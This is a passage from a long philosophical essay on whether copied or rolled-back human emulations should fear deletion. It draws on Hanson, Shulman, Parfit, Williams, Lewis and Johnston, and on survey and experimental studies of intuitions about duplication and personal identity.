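In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued in reply to the 2010 paper that so much loyalty would have large drawbacks and be mostly unnecessary. People share values more closely within teams and firms than within nations, because the parts of a large system are hard to keep in agreement while each adapts to its own circumstances. A group that relied on short-lived copies of one central person would also innovate less, since there may be no way to merge what different specialists learn into one mind. Evolution and culture have already made people fairly loyal to their teams, so increasing that loyalty might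 reduce something else, such as mental agility.

Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits. Before being copied, an emulation would agree that the copy would start with certain resources and that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay to keep running. This would favour people who accept such deals peacefully, but he thinks it would take much less selection than devotion to a superorganism would. In the discussion of Bostrom's book, he added that if a large fraction of people were willing to create copies who would earn low wages, employers would hardly need to select for that willingness.

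Shulman's copy ends because she wants what the group wants, whereas Hanson's ends because of an agreement that the owner of the hardware can enforce even if the copy has changed her mind. Hanson's version therefore doesn't need people as unusual as Shulman's does, but more of its copies could be frightened or sorry at the end.

### Groups that can afford to lose most of their members

Copies who don't protect themselves may still protect their group. Shulman imagines a war in which one side can destroy the other with a first strike, but the retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but he writes that for a superorganism it would be no worse than everyday deletion and replacement, because the group could soon run new copies on new hardware. The group would presumably defend its saved files much more fiercely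 than it would defend any one member.

He also expects that copies of one trusted file could staff a whole army, bureaucracy and police force, with fresh copies replacing old ones before their loyalties changed. Such a government could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Rival groups could use rollback to keep a treaty, by regularly returning joint teams of inspectors to an earlier save so that they could not use what they had learned to plan an attack. Hanson replied that superorganisms might be somewhat larger than today's organizations, but that Shulman had given no reason to expect them to grow to the size of a civilization.

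Shulman's other worry comes from Bostrom's 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution", which warned that unrestrained competition among emulations could largely eliminate happiness, humour and even conscious experience. The survivors might feel nothing, and so have no fear of deletion. Shulman thought coordinated copies might be able to prevent this, and proposed selecting, testing and educating the earliest emulations to be benevolent.

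## Derek Parfit's traveller who must die while his replica lives

Shulman expected some copies to accept deletion because they agreed with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters. Parfit tested this view by imagining a man in nearly the same position as a task copy. He concluded that the man had little reason to fear dying, but admitted that this was hard to believe.

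### The new scanner

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a man who often travels to Mars by teletransporter, which destroys his body as it scans him and builds a replica on Mars. One day he stays where he is, because a new scanner records travellers without destroying them. Staff then tell him that the scanner seems to have damaged his heart. The replica on Mars is healthy, but the traveller should expect to die within a few days.

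The traveller speaks to the replica over a video link. The replica tries to console him with the same thoughts that the traveller recently offered a dying friend, and the traveller finds that they help very little. The replica promises to carry on his life. He loves the traveller's wife, and together they will care for the children. He will also finish the traveller's book, since he has all of the traveller's drafts and intentions. The traveller admits that this consoles him a little. But the replica will feel nothing when the traveller's heart fails, and will live for another forty years.

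Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. The replica is on the main line, and the traveller is on a branch that ends in a few days. Parfit argues that the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, though he thinks most people would find it nearly as bad as ordinary death.

### A task copy on the branch line

At 16:55, the accountant's copy is in the traveller's position, although he is the original. She will end in five minutes, while somebody with the same past up to 9:00 that morning carries on.

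The copy at least remembers agreeing to this, whereas the traveller pressed the button expecting to wake up on Mars and learned about the new scanner only afterwards. His death is also an accident that nobody can now prevent. The operator could still save the copy by leaving her program running, so she has something to bargain for.

Her branch is shorter than his, and Parfit thinks length matters. He agrees with the philosopher Robert Nozick that an overlap of ten minutes or ten seconds can't rationally count for much. If the replica had already lived his own life for forty years, the traveller's prospect would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as survival. Parfit treats the gap since the morning's scan as a slight inconvenience and would presumably treat eight hours the same way. Deleting a copy who had been running for five years would be more serious, though he gives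 no rule for how much more.

### The argument from division

Parfit begins his defence of this conclusion with an imagined operation. A man is one of identical triplets. His body is dying, and so are his brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and put one half into each brother's body. Two people wake up, each with the man's memories and character, and each believing he is the man. Parfit assumes that either half could do the work of the whole brain. He doubts that anyone could ever divide the lower brain without harming it, but thinks the case can still show what we care about.

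The argument runs as follows:

1. The man would survive if surgeons moved his whole brain into a brother's body.
2. People have survived with one hemisphere out of action, so he would also survive if surgeons moved one half and destroyed the other.
3. If both transplants succeed, two different people wake up. He can't be both of them, and nothing could make him one rather than the other, so he is neither.
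4. His relation to each of them is the same as it would have been if the other transplant had failed. Whether that relation contains what matters can't depend on what happens in another wing of the hospital.
5. So his relation to each contains what matters in survival, even though neither of them is him.

Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He compares someone who sees division as death to someone who hears of a drug that would double his years of life and thinks that taking it would kill him.

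Parfit concludes that what matters is Relation R, which is psychological continuity or psychological connectedness. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. He writes personal identity as PI = R + U, where U means that R holds with only one future person. Most of the value lies in R, but U might make a small difference. If R held with two people who both loved the same woman and wanted to write the same book, they would get in each other's way.

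The surgeons moved living brain tissue, whereas a scanner sends only information. Parfit thinks this difference doesn't matter if the result is the same. He argues that artificial eyes would be as good as natural ones if they gave a blind person normal visual sensations and true beliefs, even though the cause would be abnormal. He accepts relation R with any cause, which would include a saved file.

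### The sleeping pill

The man whose brain will be divided is looking ahead to two lives, but the traveller and the task copy have already split from their counterparts. The replica has everything the traveller had when he pressed the button, but nothing he has thought or felt since.

Parfit compares this with taking real sleeping pills that cause retrograde amnesia. Someone who takes one may stay awake for an hour and later remember nothing of the second half-hour. If he solves a problem during that half-hour, he has to write himself a letter, because he will wake up without the solution or the intention to act on it. Parfit had taken such pills and once found such a letter under his razor.

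Taking the pill is very close to being rolled back. The Friday person is like the man during the half-hour he will forget, though she loses more than four days. Parfit says the pill exactly matches a version of his story in which nobody builds the replica until the traveller has died. As with Hanson's party drug, the match is less exact for anyone who cares about keeping the same brain.

A task copy's successor is already awake, so Parfit needs another comparison. He imagines dividing his mind for ten minutes during a physics exam, so that neither stream of thought is aware of the other. The traveller could think of the replica as his own second stream, running on Mars. But in the exam the two streams soon reunite. The pill involves a stretch of life that nobody will remember, and the exam involves two streams at once, but in neither case does one stream stop for good while the other continues.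 Parfit assumes that if these features are harmless separately, they are also harmless together.

Parfit concedes that his view is especially hard to believe here. Before pressing the button, the traveller could look forward to forty more years. Afterwards, he has to direct his concern back to the moment of the scan and then forward into his replica's life. Parfit thinks this would be difficult, but he finds the difficulty unsurprising and so doesn't consider it a good argument against his view.

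*Fission, sameness, and survival* raises a different problem, that Relation R also holds across the branches. The accountant and her copy would each count as surviving in the other while both are awake, which is not what people ordinarily mean by survival. The article suggests that the problem lies more in Parfit's terms than in his larger point.

### Bodies, brains and hardware

Bernard Williams rejected psychological continuity as a test of identity because one person could be psychologically continuous with several future people. He thought that whether a future person is me must depend only on the relation between us, and must not depend on a trivial fact. Parfit illustrates the objection with a replica on Mars who counts as the traveller as long as he is the only replica. If scientists near Jupiter then build another, the traveller ceases to exist on Mars, though nobody there notices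 any change. Williams concluded that even a single replica would not be the traveller, and that a person continues to exist only if the same body does.

Parfit replies that a brain can also divide, so bodily continuity has the same problem. He proposes asking whether the traveller's relation to the person on Mars contains what matters, rather than whether they are the same person, because nothing that happens near Jupiter can change the answer. This is a good reply to Williams's argument about branching, but it is less likely to persuade someone who cares about keeping his own body.

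Animalists hold that each of us is a living human organism. They typically reject Parfit's claim about whole-brain transplants, because the transplant moves only an organ and leaves the animal behind. Goldwater (2021) remarks in *Uploads, Faxes, and You* that, on this view, it seems a person can't be extracted and downloaded into a new body. Animalists could still agree with Parfit that identity isn't what matters, and care about whoever ends up with their memories.

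These views give a biological human a reason to fear being uploaded. They are less useful to someone who is already an emulation, because she isn't an organism and the nearest thing she has to a brain is the machine she runs on. If she had to stay on one machine to survive, a routine hardware upgrade would kill her, and few emulations could live comfortably believing that.

Parfit discusses an imaginary community whose members live this way. Thomas Nagel, who thought that a person is essentially his brain, imagined a machine that once a year destroys everyone over thirty and builds a replica of each with a younger body. Nagel allowed that using it would not be irrational for beings who identified with the whole series of bodies. Parfit adds a daily recording, which serves as a backup in case of accidents. He also supposes that the members choose never to make two replicas of someone at once,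 because they think division is not quite as good as ordinary survival. They might therefore accept a rollback to yesterday's recording but refuse to make a task copy.

### David Lewis on people who share a past

David Lewis agreed with Parfit that Relation R matters, but he wanted to keep the ordinary belief that identity matters. He therefore rejected the claim that the man with the divided brain is neither of the people who wake up. On Lewis's account, two people existed all along and shared their early life, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, there were already two accountants at 8:55, and one of them would end at 17:00.

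Parfit objected that the shorter-lived person survives only through somebody else. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answers that before the split the two people share every thought, so neither can want survival for herself alone. They can want at least one of them to survive, which Lewis calls the weak desire, or both, which he calls the strong desire. He argues that the weak desire is what counts, because the longer-lived person plainly gets what she wanted from survival even though the strong desire is unsatisfied for both of them.

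Lewis tests this with survival insurance from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*. A technician records a person's mind from time to time and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis thinks anyone who would be fairly satisfied with this insurance has mainly the weak desire.

Lewis's answer works at 8:55, when the accountants share their thoughts. Parfit's discussion of Lewis's account also starts before the division. By 16:55 the copy has been thinking for herself all day, and nothing in Lewis's argument prevents her from wanting her own survival. Lewis may have explained why an emulation could calmly buy the insurance, but a copy who is about to die needs a different reason to be calm.

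### Mark Johnston on ordinary self-concern

Mark Johnston accepts much of what Parfit says about division but still thinks identity ordinarily matters. *Johnston on Fission* (Garrett 2004) quotes him as saying that he would not sacrifice much to ensure that only one of the two transplants succeeded. But Johnston holds that when we care about our own futures, we assume that there is a definite answer about who we will be and that only one future person will continue our lives. Neither assumption holds in a case of division. He thinks it would then be sensible to care about the two resulting people as we care about our future selves, as "a reasonable extension of self-concern in a bizarre case", but that this doesn't settle whether identity matters in an ordinary life.

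Johnston's *Reasons and reductionism* (1992) ends by defending boundaries that reflect our deepest practical concerns but no deeper division in nature. If those concerns survive criticism, he thinks, the boundaries are as deep as any boundary can be. He told the magazine The ORB that he had early doubts about turning intuitions on who survives into strict conditions.

Garrett is unconvinced. He says identity usually becomes indefinite when something is missing, whereas in division everything is present twice. He also thinks Johnston needs to show that having a single successor is a condition of self-concern and doesn't merely happen to accompany it.

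Even if Johnston is right, the extended self-concern he describes applies to somebody who is about to divide. The copy at 16:55 has already divided, and nobody will continue the life she has led since 9:00. Her position looks much more like that of someone facing an ordinary death, so ordinary self-concern applies. The emulations in Hanson's economy might reasonably come to extend their concern further, since copying would no longer be bizarre for them, but a person scanned last week would probably still have the concerns she grew up with.

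### Uploading with and without the original

Chalmers considers a pessimistic argument about uploading. If the process is non-destructive, the biological original gets up from the scanner, so the upload is evidently not him. Destroying the original could hardly turn the upload into him, so he would not survive destructive uploading either. Chalmers still leans towards thinking that he would survive it.

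An optimist can reply that identity sometimes depends on whether a better candidate exists. Garrett uses the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one while somebody builds a second ship from the old planks. Most people would say that the repaired ship is the original. If the owners had removed the planks without replacing them, the ship rebuilt from them would have been the original. Similarly, an upload might be the person only when no biological original remains. This would help an upload after destructive uploading but not a task copy, because the accountant who kept running has the better claim.

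Hidalgo argues in *You Survive Teletransportation* that the traveller survives, and he supports this by comparing two year-long comas. The traveller could spend the year on a spaceship while his body replaces its atoms, or he could spend it being dismantled on Earth and rebuilt on Titan by a faulty teletransporter. Hidalgo sees no relevant difference between the two, and doesn't think speed matters either. But Parfit's traveller is in trouble because his replica wakes while his old body is still alive, which doesn't happen in either of Hidalgo's cases.

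Goldwater compares uploading to sending a fax, which transmits what is on the paper and leaves the paper behind. He argues that a mind could survive uploading only if it were like a novel, of which any copy is as good as any other. If it is like a painting, the upload is a reproduction. He takes no position on which it is, but rejects Chalmers's defence of uploading because it treats the mind as a particular thing. If people are like novels, deleting the accountant's copy destroys no person, only the memories it has formed that day. Williams thought that replicas of one woman would become more individual as they diverged, and that somebody might love one of them for those differences.

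In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) says that what matters is whether future experiences will be his own. Nobody knows what makes an experience belong to one person rather than another, so he thinks uploading would be "a shot in the dark". He would probably still advise a dying patient to try it, because the patient has nothing to lose. The copy at 16:55 is healthy and may have forty more years to live, so that reason does not apply.

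### Reasons for fear, and fear itself

If Parfit is right, the copy has little reason to dread 17:00, but he didn't expect such reasoning to remove the feeling. He wrote that he might fear even ordinary teletransportation, although he thought the fear irrational, and that he would probably never lose the intuition behind it. This is only one philosopher's prediction about himself, but it is notable because he knew the arguments better than almost anyone and had a strong motive to report that they worked. The traveller's disappointment at the replica's consolations is weaker evidence, since Parfit invented the traveller.

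In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) divides concern about one's future into two kinds. Derivative concern comes from caring about other things, such as finishing a book or protecting one's children. Direct concern is the dread of pain and death itself. The replica can take over nearly all of the traveller's derivative concerns, which is presumably why the replica's promises help a little. The accountant can do the same for her copy, except for anything the copy began to care about after 9:00, but the copy's direct concern would remain. Parfit found that going over his arguments stunned this concern for a while, and that his old belief returned when he forgot them. A copy who relied on this method would therefore have to go over the arguments shortly before being deleted.

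The argument that being replaced by a replica is as good as ordinary survival can also make a copy feel worse. Parfit points out that it implies ordinary survival is no better than replacement. Hidalgo similarly suggests that someone who feels little concern for a replica may have little reason to care about surviving at all. A copy who accepted every step could conclude that she never had as much to look forward to as she thought. Parfit himself was consoled, and his own death seemed less bad to him.

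### Grounds for resentment

If the argument fails, the copy may have a serious grievance. On a view like Williams's, she came into existence at 9:00 remembering an agreement that somebody else made, and the operator will end her life so that another woman can have a day off. On Lewis's account, her complaint is weaker because she was one of the two people who agreed, like someone who entered a lottery and lost.

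Parfit's 1987 paper contains a similar dispute about guilt. The traveller has committed a crime, and the police catch his replica, Backup. A judge gives Backup a life sentence because the replica has all the normal psychological connections to the criminal. Backup protests that he can't deserve punishment for something the traveller did before Backup existed. Most people would side with Backup, and a task copy could make the same protest about an agreement reached at 8:55.

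Parfit thinks the protest depends on a further fact about identity that doesn't exist. In 1984 he held that both people who wake after a division can deserve punishment for what the original did. By the same reasoning, this morning's agreement would bind the copy as much as a promise made that morning binds anyone. In 1987 he went further and concluded that if guilt for a past act requires this further fact, nobody ever deserves punishment for anything. The copy might then not be bound by the agreement, but she also couldn't think that the accountant deserved blame for making it. She would lose only a day of memories, so her remaining complaint would resemble that of a patient whose doctor gave her an amnesia drug after she had changed her mind about taking it.

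She might still refuse to do the work. Parfit considers a man torn between an unpleasant duty and a seductive desire. Before dividing, the man plans for one of the resulting people to do the duty while the other does what he desires. Parfit foresees "trouble here" because both would inherit the desire along with the plan, and the one with the duty would ask why it should fall to him. The accountant's copy has inherited a wish for a free evening along with the instruction to spend the day auditing, and she can object to that division of labour even if she isn't afraid of what happens at 17:00.

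## Surveys on whether a duplicated or teleported person survives

Parfit thought it obvious that the traveller and his replica are two people, since the replica feels nothing when the traveller pinches himself. Many philosophers have assumed that everyone thinks this way, because they take the ordinary idea of a person to rule out one person being in two places at once. If ordinary people don't think this way, a task copy might find 16:55 easier to face, because she could regard the accountant who keeps running as herself. Researchers have asked the public and professional philosophers about cases like this, but mostly about who survives and much less often about how anyone would feel.

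### Six experiments about a man called Derek

Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, tested the rule in six online experiments with 656 people in the United States (author's arithmetic). In the first, 100 adults read about Derek, a lonely man in the year 2450 who steps into a teletransporter in his house on Earth. Half read that he wanted to visit his wife on Venus, and that a man stepped out there and she hugged him. Meanwhile, on Mars, Derek's mother hugged somebody who had brought her medication. The other half read that Derek wanted to visit both his wife and his mother, and that a man stepped out on each planet at the same moment. In both versions, the house on Earth was then empty.

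Of the people who read about one arrival, 86% said Derek hugged his wife and someone else hugged his mother. Of those who read about two arrivals, 70% said Derek hugged both women. Weaver and Turri then asked both groups to tick every place where Derek was at the end of the story. In the two-arrival group, 56% ticked both Venus and Mars, compared with 2% of the one-arrival group. Very few thought he had survived on only one of the two planets.

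Of the 50 people in the two-arrival group, 35 said that Derek hugged both women, but only 28 placed him on both planets. At least seven people therefore gave answers that are hard to reconcile (author's arithmetic). They may have gone along with the story, in which both women greet the man warmly, without having a firm view about where Derek was.

Weaver and Turri changed the story five times to see whether the result would disappear. Some experiments also had a version with only one Derek, but the table gives only the answers of people who read about two Dereks.

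| Experiment | People | Story | Derek did both things | Derek was in both places | Agreed it was the same person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | Visits his wife and his mother | 70% | 56% | 70% |
| 2 | 101 | Half of his brain goes into each of two new bodies | 73% | 51% | 69% |
| 3 | 101 | Fetches clothes, or his children, from two planets | 78% | 81% | not asked |
| 4 | 154 | Spends a second, an hour or a week on both planets | 80% | 77% | 82% |
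| 5 | 100 | Spends a week on both and changes weight | 77% | 88% | 78% |
| 6 | 100 | Short version with exact clock times | 70% | 79% | 88% |

The second experiment resembles Parfit's operation on the triplets. Derek's body is wasting away, so doctors store all his memories in each half of his brain and put the halves into two bodies grown from his cells. Most participants thought that both people who wake up are the original man, whereas Parfit concluded that neither is. The participants weren't very sure, since their average agreement that the two women hugging these people were hugging the same person was not reliably above the midpoint of the scale.

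In the third experiment, Weaver and Turri removed the affectionate greetings, in case participants had simply deferred to Derek's family. The result held, whether Derek was collecting his children or his trousers. In the fourth, it didn't matter whether the two men spent a second or a week apart. In the fifth, participants answered much the same whether both men gained weight or one gained five pounds and the other lost five. The last experiment used a much shorter story, to rule out boredom and confusion about the timing.

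From the third experiment onwards, however, the two men merge at the end of the story, which a task copy can't expect to do. Both step back into the teletransporter, and a single man appears on Earth with the shirt in one hand and the trousers in the other. This is like Parfit's physics exam, in which a divided mind soon reunites. The men stay separate only in the first two experiments, where the smallest shares of people placed Derek in both places. The merging may not be the reason, because Weaver and Turri also changed the question from where Derek was at the end of the story to whether he had been in each place at any point.

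None of the six stories includes Parfit's dying traveller. Nobody is left behind on Earth, and neither Derek is about to die. To put one Derek in the position of the accountant's copy, Weaver and Turri would have had to tell participants that a machine on Mars would destroy him that evening while the other Derek, on Venus, lived on.

The majority's answer could be used to argue that this Derek should be calm or terrified. If both men are Derek, then Derek will still be alive tomorrow, which is roughly what Hanson expects a task copy to tell herself. But the man the machine is about to destroy is also Derek, and he might well object. Respondents who chose both Venus and Mars haven't said whether the man on Mars would be content to die as long as the other one lived.

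There is another reason to doubt that we can learn much about fear from the answer. Weaver and Turri note that the psychologist Lance Rips and his colleagues got similar answers about an animal that goes through a duplicating machine, and that Rips later got them about an iceberg that splits in two. Many people said that both resulting things were the original. An iceberg has nothing to lose by ceasing to exist, so people can evidently make this judgement without considering what would matter to the thing that splits. Weaver and Turri suggest that we may track people partly by the same basic criteria we use for objects.

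Weaver and Turri also left out psychological change. Their stories include a difference in weight between the two Dereks, but no new opinions, plans or friendships. Weaver and Turri suspect that drastic psychological changes might lead people to call the men different persons, but such an experiment would be hard to interpret, because people might also say that a single man who changed that much had become a different person. They also ask whether anyone would accept that one person was in a hundred places at once. Hanson's plumber, who makes a thousand copies a day, would be a severe test of this. After one day of auditing, the accountant's copy is probably similar enough to Derek after a week on Mars that most participants would call her the accountant. After five years they might not, and she would have much more to lose by then.

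### Philosophers on teleportation and uploading

Professional philosophers are much more pessimistic about surviving teleportation than Weaver and Turri's participants. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey that 1,785 philosophers completed in 2020, about 23% of those invited. The survey included a question about the teletransporter and added one about mind uploading, described as replacing the brain with a digital emulation.

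| | Survival | Death | Other answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

The figures for survival and death include philosophers who only leaned towards each answer. Both are far below the 86% of ordinary readers who identified the man on Venus as Derek, even though those readers could have answered that someone else hugged his wife. Part of the gap may come from how the questions were asked. Weaver and Turri told a story in which a wife is happy to see her husband, while the teletransporter item in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* has no story and asks only "death or survival?" The word "death" may lead readers to worry about something they would never consider while enjoying a story about a reunion.

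Philosophers' opinions about the teletransporter have changed little since a 2009 survey. For a fair comparison, Bourget and Chalmers included only similar departments in both years and counted anyone who skipped the question under "other". The share choosing survival went from 36.2% to 36.0% and the share choosing death from 31.1% to 34.3%, so survival was still slightly ahead in this group. Among people who answered both times, the share choosing survival fell from 39.5% to 35.9%. The uploading question has no earlier figure.

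Shulman relied on the 2009 figures. The uploading result would give him a smaller pool, but more than a quarter of philosophers is still plenty for his argument. The limit he acknowledged in the teletransporter question also applies to the uploading question. The survey has no question about a copy who runs alongside the original, or about someone restored from an old save.

Philosophers who think a person survives when a teletransporter rebuilds their body from information usually think a person can also survive uploading as a program. The correlation between the two views was 0.65 among 806 philosophers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This was among the strongest correlations in the survey.

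More philosophers call uploading death than say the same of teletransportation, and some of them may doubt that software could feel anything. Philosophers who thought that AI systems are or could be conscious were more likely to say that an uploaded person survives. The correlation was 0.36, the same as between survival and the psychological view of personal identity. If a philosopher calls uploading death because the program would have no experiences, her answer can't help us predict how an emulation would react to deletion. An emulation who fears deletion does have experiences, contrary to her view, but may still be unsure about identity.

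One question in the survey asked philosophers to choose for themselves. Offered immortality, 44.9% said they would accept it and 41.3% said they would not. These figures include respondents who volunteered to answer extra questions, and they seem to have been keener on living forever. Among those who were assigned the question, 36.7% would accept and 44.1% would decline, with people who skipped it or didn't know the issue included in the total. Many philosophers therefore say they could accept that their lives will end, but a person can reject immortality and still be horrified to learn that her life will end within days.

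### Who approves of uploading

Surveys of the public have mostly asked whether uploading is morally acceptable. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues surveyed 1,007 native English speakers online. Participants read about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots that replace his brain cells one at a time and copy the brain's functions onto a computer. When the robots finish, they shut down, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated nine statements about him, such as that his decision was appalling, and the researchers averaged the ratings into an approval score from 1 to 7.

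People who believed that nothing follows death approved most, with an average of 4.58. Those who were unsure averaged 4.21, and those who believed in some kind of afterlife averaged 3.91. Approval was also lower among people who felt that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things, but this correlation was small (−0.19) and accounts for less than 4% of the differences between people (author's arithmetic). Laakasuo and colleagues consider several explanations, including that people who expect to leave a legacy may see no need for technological immortality, or may regard uploading as a violation of the natural order. The analysis was exploratory and could not show which explanation was correct.

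They also cite a 2018 study by members of the same group, which found that people with more anxiety about death judged uploading more favourably. This is the closest the approval surveys come to measuring fear. It also bears on who would be uploaded. Hanson and Shulman imagine employers choosing people who don't mind ending, but the earliest volunteers might choose themselves, and many might do so because they badly want to avoid dying. If so, the first emulations could be more afraid of deletion than the average person. They might welcome backups, and even accept losing a few days to a rollback after an accident, but refuse absolutely to be task copies.

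That inference is uncertain, because approving of a scientist in a story is very different from volunteering. Someone might also approve out of sympathy for people who fear death, or because she enjoys science fiction, which earlier studies had also linked to approval. The same studies found more approval among people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends. Such a person might readily order a copy to do her work, and the copy would probably be just as willing to deceive her to stay alive.

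A backup might calm a fearful person. According to Laakasuo and colleagues, Kenneth Vail and colleagues found in a 2020 experiment that telling atheists about the possibility of greatly extending life by natural means reduced their fear of death. The title of the paper by Vail and colleagues makes the narrower claim that the message weakened the effect of reminders of death on how strongly atheists defended their worldview. In either case, the comfort came from the prospect of living longer. An emulation with a recent save can have that prospect if she thinks of the restored person as herself, whereas a task copy has been told that her own program will stop.

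Laakasuo and colleagues had the scientist's body die in the story so that participants wouldn't think about two copies of the same mind. This made the story simpler, but the scores therefore don't measure what people think about copying. Some participants may also have read the story as a man committing suicide. The 2018 study used the same story, and controlling for people's attitudes to suicide did not weaken its other results.

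### Choosing which of two patients dies

Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, came closer to the question of deletion by making participants decide whose life would end. They asked 290 Americans to think of someone close to them, such as a parent, spouse or friend, and then read a story in which a mad scientist kidnaps this person and swaps their brain with a stranger's. Some participants read that the patient with the loved one's brain thinks and acts just as the loved one did. Others read that both patients have lost all their memories, or that both have lost their moral conscience and no longer care about the people they used to love. Both patients later fall ill, and there is enough medicine for only one.

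When there was no psychological change, 76% said that the patient with the loved one's brain was the loved one. After the memory loss 63% said so, and after the loss of conscience 51%. More participants chose to save this patient in every case, at 81%, 86% and 67%. So when the patient had forgotten everything, at least 23% of participants saved a patient they had not identified as their loved one (author's arithmetic). Their views about identity did not determine what they thought should happen to the patient. They could save one patient or neither, and may have felt that they owed something to whatever was left of a parent or friend.

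Participants were less attached to a patient without a conscience. After that loss, 23% would save neither patient, compared with 5% after the memory loss. Part of this did not hold when Everett and colleagues told 288 other people the same story, except that both patients were slowly dying and the participant could take one home to care for. Whether the patient had lost memories, conscience or nothing made no reliable difference to judgements of identity. More people declined to take either patient home after a loss of conscience (32%) or of memories (28%) than after no change (16%), and the two losses did not differ reliably.

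The person restored by a rollback has lost far less than these patients. She has forgotten four days but kept her conscience and all her older memories, so her family would presumably see her as the same person and look after her. The Friday person could take some comfort from that. She could also find it lonely, because if everyone readily accepts the restored person, perhaps nobody will mourn the one who ended.

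Everett and colleagues wrote partly in reply to the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom, who had objected that people in such studies may be judging similarity rather than identity. Somebody who says that an old friend "isn't the same person" since his accident means that he has changed, not that he is literally someone else. Lithuanian has separate phrases for the two meanings, *tas pats* for "the very same" and *toks pats* for "just like". Everett and colleagues describe a study by Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika that used both phrases. When the wording made clear that the question was about being the very same person, Lithuanians were more likely to say that someone who had lost his memories was still that person.

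The same ambiguity may affect the answers about Derek. Weaver and Turri's participants could have meant that the men on Venus and Mars were the same individual, or that both had an equal right to the name, much as two copies of a novel are both the novel. A copy who is about to end could accept the second meaning and take no comfort from it, because she already knows that the accountant is just like her and wants to know whether she herself will experience the evening.

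### Asking the person who would end

All of these studies ask participants about something that happens to someone else. Participants read about Derek or a scientist, or decide for a kidnapped relative without learning what the relative wants. The question put to philosophers is also about a traveller in general. No survey published up to October 2026 appears to have asked people directly how they would react if they were copied and the copy was due for deletion, or if somebody was about to roll them back.

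Such a survey would not be difficult to write. Half of the participants could imagine being the accountant at 8:55 and say whether they would make the copy. The others could imagine waking at 9:00, hearing that they are the copy, and deciding whether to do the audit, ask for more time or try to get away. Researchers could ask separately about fear and anger, since a person might feel one without the other. If Hanson is right that people can come to see ending as forgetting, the two groups should eventually give similar answers. If the first group would willingly make the copy but the second would ask for more time or try to get away, that would support the commenter on Hanson's blog who wanted the operator to ask the copy again.

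Such a survey would still measure what people imagine they would feel. Weaver and Turri paid their participants 40 cents for about three minutes of reading, and the participants probably felt little fear for Derek. A frightened person at 16:55 would have had all day to think about it. A survey could also overstate people's fear, because those who dread the idea in a questionnaire might get used to it after living among copies for years. Until somebody runs such a survey, the existing ones mainly show that many people don't find it absurd for one person to be in two places. An employer could use that belief to persuade someone to make a copy, but we don't know whether the copy would still find it persuasive by the end of the day.

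## Experiments on pain after memory loss

An operator might try to calm an emulation before a painful procedure by promising to roll her back first, so that she would forget the warning and the days she spent dreading the pain. Bernard Williams thought nobody would find such a promise comforting, and experimenters have since asked people about cases like his.

### Why forgetting the warning doesn't help

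In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) imagines being in the power of a man who says he will torture him tomorrow. The man then adds that before the torture, Williams will forget the announcement, then that he will forget everything else he now remembers, and finally that he will have false memories copied from another living person's brain. None of this reassures Williams, and the changes to his mind give him something else to fear. He could also wake from an accident in great pain with complete amnesia, and he wouldn't like to learn that this was going to happen to him.

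He explains this by saying that pain depends very little on character or belief, so torture will hurt someone regardless of what she remembers. Other fears depend much more on character and belief. Someone who is terrified of heights has reason to dread finding herself on a mountain, unless she learns that a treatment will cure her first. Someone who dreads meeting a person because of what happened between them has less reason to if she will have forgotten it by then.

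Suppose the operator tells the Friday person that he will restore Monday's save at 17:00 and then run a painful test on whoever wakes. If she is also dreading a colleague she quarrelled with on Wednesday, the rollback removes that worry, because the restored person won't remember the quarrel, but it doesn't prevent the pain. Williams's captive still has reason to be afraid even though he loses all his memories, and she would lose only four days and eight hours of hers.

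She could dread the rollback as well. Williams points out that many people are appalled by the prospect of going mad, even if they would be content once mad. The Friday person might similarly hate the thought of losing her week, even if she was certain the restored person would be cheerful.

The comparison is weakened by the fact that Williams's captive keeps the same living brain throughout, while the restored person comes from Monday's file. The Friday person could tell herself that the operator will hurt a different branch. But Williams wasn't strict about keeping the same brain. He allowed that a man could still have his memories if a device held the information from his brain while surgeons repaired or even renewed the brain, and the information was then put back.

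The operator could also leave the program running and, instead of loading Monday's save, erase the week's memories one at a time until the program's state matched that save exactly. Both methods leave the same program on the same machine. If the Friday person would fear the test after a slow erasure, she needs a reason not to fear it after a quick restoration.

### The same exchange told another way

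Williams begins his article with a story that supports the opposite conclusion. A machine will exchange the memories and characters of two people, A and B. An experimenter will then give $100,000 to the person in one body and torture the person in the other. Before the exchange, he asks A and B to choose selfishly which body gets which. If A chooses the money for B's body and the experimenter agrees, the person who wakes in B's body remembers making the choice and is glad of it. A seems to have been wise to choose the money for the body that would have his memories.

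But the captive's story describes A's half of this exchange. Williams connects the two cases with six steps, which run from simple amnesia, through changes of character and invented memories, to a complete swap. The last step changes only what happens to B's body, so if A was right to fear the pain before that step, Williams can't see why A should stop fearing it afterward. Williams ends up unsure which option would be wise, and finds this disturbing.

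An operator could put an emulation in much the same position. Before the rollback, he saves Friday's state and starts it on a second machine, where nobody will hurt her. Then he restores Monday's save on the first machine and runs the painful test there. If the Friday person continues on whichever machine has her memories, she can expect to avoid the pain. By the reasoning in the captive's story, starting the second machine doesn't change what will happen to her on the first, so she should be as frightened as before.

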